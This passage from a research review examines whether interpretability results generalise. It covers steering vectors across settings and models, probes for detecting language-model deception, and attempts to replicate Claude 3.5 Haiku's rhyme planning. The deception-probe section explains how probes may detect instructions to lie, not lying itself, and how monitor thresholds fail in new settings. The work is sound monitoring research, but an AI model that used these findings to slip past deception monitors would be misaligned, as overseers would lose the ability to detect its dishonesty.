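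Tan and colleagues also added instructions to the prompts that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Datasets with effective vectors on the original prompts tended to have effective ones on the altered prompts too, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. However, the effects were weaker on average, which a rank correlation can miss because it would stay high even if every vector lost half its effect. The vectors tended to transfer better when the model's unsteered behaviour was similar in both settings. This is a problem because people often want steering to produce behaviour that a model doesn't normally show.

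Later studies have found both successes and failures:

- **From mathematics to other reasoning:** In *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026), a vector fitted on mathematics raised the scores of four small models on a coding benchmark by 1.5 to 3 percentage points. The models and the vector came from the same training method, so the vector might not help other models.
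- **Between question sets:** *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) reports on vectors that make a model's written reasoning acknowledge cues in the prompt. Their effect depended mainly on where the researchers tested them, not on where they had made them. For one model, vectors from question sets on which steering did little still worked on another set.
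- **Between models:** In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) retested three other steering methods, which earlier researchers had tried on only a handful of models, on up to 36. Many models showed no improvement, and some did worse.
- **At greater strength:** In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), about a quarter of prompts resisted steering at ordinary strengths. Very strong steering nearly always shifted the logits, but often made the text incoherent or irrelevant.

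The second result shows that a failed test can mislead too. A researcher who saw no effect on similar questions could have discarded a vector that worked elsewhere. A vector may show little effect, for instance, because the model already acknowledges nearly every cue and has little room to improve.

A steering vector can also transfer to a new setting but work best at a different strength. In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, Pinto (2026) applied vectors from ordinary chat, for behaviours such as refusal, to agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task in several steps. He measured the strength needed for half the full effect. Compared with chat, Gemma-3-12B needed 62% as much strength when run as an agent, Llama-3.1-8B needed 21% more, and Qwen2.5-3B needed about the same. Someone who tested only one strength could therefore conclude that steering was weaker or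 stronger in agents, depending on the strength they chose. Pinto had also registered a method for predicting the change, but it failed on new cases.

In the largest of these studies, *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) generated 1.4 million steered answers from three small models, covering 150 concepts and 50 prompts. They counted an answer as a success if it included the concept and still responded coherently to the prompt. Only 11% to 23% succeeded, depending on the model and method. These figures include many answers steered too weakly or too strongly, so a carefully tuned vector should do better. Success rates varied more between concepts than between prompts. Surface features of the text, such as emojis, were the hardest to produce, with success rates of 7% to 15%.

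Fan and colleagues could partly predict these outcomes. Their classifier used the model's activity during the first few tokens of an answer to judge whether steering would be too weak, successful or too strong. It scored around 0.7 on concepts it had not seen, where 1 is perfect. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) uses a method that needs no steered text. It converts the activity in earlier layers directly into logits and measures how well the concept shows up there. Across 24 kinds of concept in five models, this measure had a correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with how well steering worked.

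So steering failures follow a pattern, and researchers can use a vector more safely if they know in advance where it is likely to fail. But Billa's measure predicts whether steering will work for a given kind of concept at a given layer, so it wouldn't identify the 30% of questions in the invented example on which steering has the opposite effect.

### Probes for deception

A probe that detects deception would be valuable because a model's words may give no sign of it. But the probe would have to work on kinds of deception that weren't in its training data.

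For *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers trained five probes on pairs of honest and deceptive examples. The instructions at the start differed, but the model's answers were identical. They then used two new tests:

| Test | What separates honest from deceptive examples | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Training setting | The instructions | 1.000 |
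| "AI Liar" | The instructions | 0.992 |
| "Roleplaying" | The content of the answers | 0.706 |

Three of the five probes were perfect in the training setting, and four scored above 0.95 on "AI Liar". But on "Roleplaying", the best probe ranked a deceptive answer above an honest one only about 71% of the time.

The researchers suggest that the difference comes from how each dataset defines deception. In the first two tests, the answers have the same words in both conditions, so the probe has to rely on how the instructions changed the model's activity. It may therefore be detecting that someone told the model to deceive. Such a probe would be little use against a model that deceives without being told to.

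An earlier probe, which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research trained on Llama-3.3-70B, did much better on the same roleplaying test, scoring 0.964 according to the newer study. The newer study suggests that model size may explain the gap, since other researchers have found that the difference between true and false statements shows up more clearly in larger models. This is plausible, so 0.706 shouldn't be taken as a limit on deception probes in general. Training the same kind of probe on several sizes of one model would test the explanation.

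A high AUC in each setting isn't enough for a practical monitor, which also needs a threshold for raising an alarm. Suppose honest answers score 1 and deceptive ones 2 in the training setting, but 3 and 4 in a new one. The AUC is perfect in both settings, but a threshold of 1.5, which separates honest from deceptive answers in the first, would flag every honest answer in the second. When the researchers pooled their two new tests, the highest AUC was 0.722.

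Success on new subjects can also be misleading. *Rift* (2026) describes a probe trained on lies about one subject, such as geography, and tested on lies about science and history. All the lies came from prompts that began by proposing a game of fiction, while the honest answers came from short, direct questions. *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned to recognise this difference between the prompts.

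Researchers could separate deception from instructions to deceive by including cases where a model is told to lie but tells the truth, and cases where it lies without being told to. A probe that detects the instruction rather than deception would flag the truthful answers and miss the lies. The data would also need honest fiction, so that the probe couldn't succeed by recognising roleplay.

### Detection, steering and explanation

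Claims that something exists have held up best on new inputs. A feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and images, and badly labelled features in Llama don't change that. Claims about average effects have held up next best, since steering vectors that work well in one setting often work in another, if less strongly. Claims about what will happen on a single prompt, or at a fixed steering strength, have held up much worse.

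Detection seems to carry over more reliably than steering, although the studies score them too differently for an exact comparison. A probe needs only a pattern that accompanies the concept, so it works on any inputs where the two still occur together. They apparently did in "AI Liar" but not in "Roleplaying". Steering also requires later layers to respond to the direction in the right way, which a feature's activity predicts poorly. Ronge and colleagues point to a check in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, which found that a direct estimate of a feature's influence on the output predicted the effect of removing the feature much better than its activity did.

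Explanations have held up worst, partly because detection and steering can work even when the explanation is wrong. The layer 29 feature would detect coffee in most text, and turning it down should suppress the word "coffee". Both results would seem to confirm its label until someone tried a sentence about a funeral. A researcher who only wants to detect or steer can measure success on the inputs that matter and doesn't need to know what the direction represents. A claim to have found the model's concept of coffee, or of deception, must also hold on inputs chosen to separate that concept from whatever usually accompanies it.

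## Did the finding that a model plans its rhymes hold up elsewhere?

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) reported in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes plans its rhymes. Before writing the second line of a couplet, it chooses a rhyming word, then writes a line that leads up to it. A model could instead improvise, choosing a rhyme only when it reaches the last word. The paper's most detailed evidence for planning came from one couplet, and researchers have since looked for the same mechanism in more than 20 other models.

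### The carrot and the rabbit

The prompt gave the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Haiku added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To trace the word "rabbit", Lindsey and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, with 30 million features that together approximate the model's MLP blocks. They found features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the newline token, before the model had written any of the second line, although they had expected it to improvise.

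They then suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added a "green" feature, intervening on one prompt token at a time. This changed the probability of the final word only when they intervened on the newline.

Another experiment tested whether the planned word affects the rest of the line. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit" at the newline, Haiku no longer compared the hunger to a rabbit and instead wrote that it was "a powerful habit". This is the best evidence of planning in the study, because suppressing "rabbit" should not change the earlier words if the model chooses its rhyme only at the last word.

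Finally, they injected features for "rabbit" or "green" at the start of the second line in a random sample of 25 poems. The line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. This shows that the injected features can control the ending, but not that Haiku normally controls it that way. They found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they investigated. Their evidence doesn't show whether the transcoder missed some of these features or Haiku doesn't always plan.

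Lindsey and colleagues are cautious about generalizing the result. They call their case studies existence proofs, say that their tools gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and describe the published examples as a biased sample.

### The same couplet in a later Claude model

A year later, Anthropic researchers tested the couplet again with a larger model, Claude Opus 4.6, and a different method. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of the model to describe an internal state in words and another to turn the description back into a state. The description of the state at the newline mentioned a rabbit. The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese", converted the original and edited descriptions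 into states, and added the difference to the model's activity at the newline. At a high enough strength, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the steering worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd.

This supports the original finding because both the model and the method were new. But the couplet was the same, and the unsteered second line that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues show is word for word the one Haiku wrote. That line had been public since March 2025, so Opus may have memorised it. The newline would then hold the ending of a remembered line, not a plan for a new one. Repeating the result on unpublished couplets would rule this out.

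### Which open models use the newline?

Outside researchers can't examine Haiku's internals, so they have studied open models instead. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They built steering vectors from first lines with different rhymes, such as "sick" and "pain", and added each vector at a single token.

Steering the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model, but steering the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. The last-word result alone is weak evidence of planning, because the second line has to rhyme with that word. A model that chose its rhyme only at the end of the second line would still attend to the altered representation of that word, so its rhyme could change without any planning.

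Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared the two positions by activation patching, which needs neither a transcoder nor a steering vector. They ran 14 models on pairs of first lines that differed in their last word, such as "fright" and "fear". They copied the state at one position, in every layer, from one run into the other, and counted how often the second line took the new rhyme. These are five of the models:

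| Model | New rhyme after patching the last word | New rhyme after patching the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 1B | 59% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |

Gemma 3 27B was the only one of the 14 models that clearly used the newline. Ma and Rui traced most of the effect to five attention heads that carry information from the rhyme word to the newline. Patching only what those heads carried to the newline produced the new rhyme in 57% of completions, compared with 63% when the newline's whole state was patched at the best single layer. These percentages are rough because they come from five pairs of lines with 20 samples each, but the gap between Gemma 3 27B and the other models is very large.

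In the largest Qwen and Llama models, a probe could still recover information about the coming rhyme from the model's state at the newline, but changing that state had almost no effect on the rhyme. A study that used only probes would have reported planning at the newline in all three model families.

### Does the rhyme shape the words before it?

A model might also keep its plan at the last word of the first line instead of at the newline. The test is then whether the chosen rhyme affects the middle of the second line, as it did when Haiku switched to "a powerful habit".

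Maar and colleagues found that other models also plan their rhymes. They took second lines that a model had written, removed the last word, and had the model complete them without seeing the first line. In every model, the new word belonged to the original rhyme family more often than chance, so the earlier words must have favoured that rhyme. When they steered a model towards a different rhyme, the lines it wrote favoured the new rhyme about as strongly. For example, Gemma 2 9B originally ended a line about a bird with "where true joy will sing", but when steered towards words like "light", it wrote "bathed in a golden light". They conclude that planning is universal in language models with at least 1 billion parameters.

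Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, reached a more cautious conclusion with Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They found good evidence of planning on a simpler task, where a model completes "Someone who handles financial records is" and has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes "accountant". Only the 14-billion-parameter model did this reliably. It had features for "accountant" that made "an" more likely, and suppressing them made "an" less likely. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters had weaker versions of the same mechanism.

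Hanna and Ameisen found much less planning in couplets. Near the end of the second line, certain features made the larger models attend to the end of the first line and retrieve its rhyme. When the researchers changed the rhyme features at that position in the first line, the second line ended in the new rhyme about 40% of the time in these models. But the words that a model wrote before the new rhyme made that rhyme no more likely than the original words did. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that even the larger models seldom plan far ahead. Later work cites their paper as a reproduction of rhyme planning, which overstates its result for couplets.

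The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model towards the new rhyme while they tested whether the earlier words helped, which could have hidden a small benefit. Maar and colleagues' test is more sensitive, but it doesn't show how early the plan takes effect. A line that ends "in the" already favours "night", so a model that planned only the last three words would pass the test. Hanna and Ameisen found a few features that seem to prepare short phrases like this.

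In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the original carrot prompt to the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B, which wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". They counted a feature as planning only if it pointed to a later word and if suppressing it changed the next word, changed something in between, and removed the later word. No feature met these conditions, though some did when the same model wrote computer code. In one program, the model needed a "1" later in the line, and suppressing features for "1" made it close a bracket early instead of writing the comma that would have led to the "1". Nainani and colleagues conclude that planning is not universal. Maar and colleagues say the opposite, but much of the disagreement is about what counts as planning.

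### Three claims in one experiment

Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, makes the original claim easier to test by dividing it into three:

1. The intervention works at only one position.
2. That position is the newline before the line.
3. Features for the planned word are active there before the model writes the line.

The first claim can be true of a model that improvises. Suppose a prompt ends just before the rhyme word. The state at the last token feeds directly into the choice of the next word, so pushing that state towards "around" makes the model more likely to write "around", whether or not it had planned anything. A push at an earlier token can affect that choice only through attention, and will usually have less effect. If pushing works at only one position, that may therefore show only where it is easiest to force a word into the output. The second and third claims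 make the result evidence of planning, because the newline comes several words before the rhyme.

Jacopin tested four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters and several open transcoders, in seven setups. In one, the third line of a poem ended with "about" and the fourth stopped at "And found a hidden passage". Jacopin suppressed features for words like "about" and injected one for "around", moving the intervention from token to token. In Gemma 2 2B, this raised the probability of "around" from about 5 in 100 million to 48 in 100.

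All seven setups had a single effective position, which was the last token of the prompt in six of them and the token before that in the seventh, never the newline. The probabilities changed enough to affect the text in only two setups. Random features also had their largest effect at the last token, though it was much smaller, so the location is little evidence about rhyme. A version of Gemma with random weights showed no comparable effect, so the size of the effect does depend on training.

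An earlier paper had presented the same pattern as a replication of the planning site. Three months later, *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) corrected this, after further experiments showed that the newline had no effect on the rhyme.

These prompts left the model only one word to write, so there was nothing to plan. Jacopin therefore also ended the prompts at the newline and had the models write the whole fourth line. In Gemma 2 2B, injecting "around" at the newline made the line start with that word in 703 of 720 samples, but did not change the rhyme. A typical line was "Around the beach he soon found out", which still rhymes with "about".

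None of Jacopin's counts shows a convincing effect on the rhyme. The number of lines ending in the injected rhyme family rose from 21 to 38 out of 720, but a line could count as a success by repeating "around" at the end. In a second, unplanned count that excluded lines in which the injected word had already appeared, the number fell from 20 to 4.

The last experiment used no transcoder. Jacopin took pairs of poems that were identical up to the last word of the third line, and replaced all the activity in every layer at one poem's newline with the other's. Gemma 2 2B then used the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 of 1,260 without the replacement (p = 0.12). The lines came from only seven pairings, but an effect as large as the 67% in Gemma 3 27B would have been obvious.

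### Why the small models differ from Haiku

A likely reason for the different results is the size of the transcoders. Anthropic's had 30 million features and Jacopin's had at most 2.5 million, so Jacopin's may have lacked features for planned words. The researchers also looked for features differently. Lindsey and colleagues worked backwards from "rabbit" to whatever had contributed to it. Jacopin had no tool for this and searched for features that directly raise the probability of a rhyming word, which favours features that act just before the model writes the word.

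These choices greatly affect steering results. In one of Jacopin's setups, replacing the injected feature with another changed the increase in the target word's probability from 3.5-fold to 33,860-fold. But the choices can't explain the patching result, because that experiment involved no features. Jacopin could run the patching experiment only on Gemma 2 2B, since the small Llama model rarely rhymed on the required prompts. Ma and Rui partly address this limitation with their own patching experiment, in which the output of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters depended on the last word and not on the newline.

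The difference in prompts probably isn't the main reason either. Jacopin used four-line poems because Gemma 2 2B rhymed only when given two rhyming lines first, whereas Haiku needed only one line. But Nainani and colleagues found no planning in the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B with the original couplet.

The remaining possible explanation is a difference between the models themselves. Jacopin estimates that Haiku is 100 to 1,000 times the size of the open models in the study, and two results suggest that size matters. Planning in simple sentences increased with size in Qwen3, and in Gemma 3 the newline began to control the rhyme between 12 and 27 billion parameters. But size can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 3.1 70B doesn't use the newline and Gemma 2 9B does. Something about a model's design or training must matter too, but nobody has identified it yet.

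Jacopin describes the result as a boundary condition, not a refutation, which is fair because none of these experiments tested Haiku. They can't show that Lindsey and colleagues were wrong about it, but they do limit what anyone can infer from Haiku about other models. An earlier version of the paper concluded that the small models improvise, but Jacopin withdrew this after reviewers pointed out that failing to find a plan doesn't prove there isn't one.

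### Grading the claim

The grade the evidence deserves depends on how the claim is worded. "This model sometimes plans rhymes" is a claim about Haiku, and the relevant comparison is between the newline and other positions in the prompt. "Language models plan ahead" extends the claim to other models, which Lindsey and colleagues didn't do. The table shows the answers to ICEMAN's five questions, as adapted for circuits, for both versions.

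| Question | "This model sometimes plans rhymes" | "Language models plan ahead" |
|---|---|---|
| Correct prediction in advance? | Probably raises credibility | Probably lowers it |
| Support from other evidence? | Probably raises | Probably lowers |
| Chance unlikely? | Probably raises | Definitely lowers |
| Few things tried, or a correction? | Probably lowers | Definitely lowers |
| No arbitrary thresholds? | Probably lowers | Probably lowers |
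| **Overall** | **Moderate** | **Low** |

Lindsey and colleagues had expected the model to improvise its rhymes, so they had not planned the discovery. But their tracing had pointed to the newline before they intervened there, and they had labelled the features before measuring the effects. This was effectively a correct prediction, made without a protocol. For other models, they said only that they suspected similar mechanisms, which is too vague to be proved wrong.

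The results from Opus 4.6 and Gemma 3 27B show that a newline can control a rhyme in other models. They support the Haiku finding indirectly, since nobody outside Anthropic has been able to retest Haiku. The evidence for the general claim that models plan their rhymes is mixed. Maar and colleagues' experiments on the middle of the line support it, but the couplet results from Qwen3 and Gemma 2 2B count against it.

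A strict reader could rate the narrow claim lower for not ruling out chance, because the original study reports no significance test and compared positions in only one poem. But few lines would end in "green" or "rabbit" by chance, let alone 70% of them. For the general claim, the important comparison is between models. The gap between 67% in Gemma 3 27B and 2% in Llama 3.1 70B is far too large to be chance, so planning at the newline is not a general property of language models, even large ones.

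The carrot couplet is a published success from a larger set of attempts, and Lindsey and colleagues don't report how many features and strengths they tried. The random sample of 25 poems partly makes up for this, so the narrow claim avoids the lowest rating for number of things tried. The sample doesn't help the general claim, because that claim extends a hand-picked case from one model to all the others.

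The original study doesn't report its steering strength. This choice could have made a large difference, since the best strength in Jacopin's setups ranged from 1 to 25. The general claim also depends on an arbitrary threshold, the definition of planning. All 23 models in the study by Maar and colleagues plan if it is enough for the rhyme to have some influence on earlier words, but very few do if the plan has to be present at the newline.

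The general claim can rate no higher than low, because two of the answers definitely lower its credibility. The narrow claim probably deserves more than a moderate rating, because choosing the best example doesn't undermine a claim that examples exist. It also passes a test that ICEMAN lacks, since we wouldn't expect the switch to "a powerful habit" if Haiku were improvising. It is reasonable to believe that Haiku planned the rhyme "rabbit" and plans in some other poems, but we don't know how often.

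Someone with access to Haiku could find out by running Jacopin's patching experiment on new couplets, including some where the transcoder showed no planned word. If replacing the newline's activity also changed the rhyme in those poems, the transcoder probably failed to capture the plan. If it changed the rhyme only in poems where the transcoder did show a planned word, Haiku probably plans some rhymes at the newline and chooses the rest another way.
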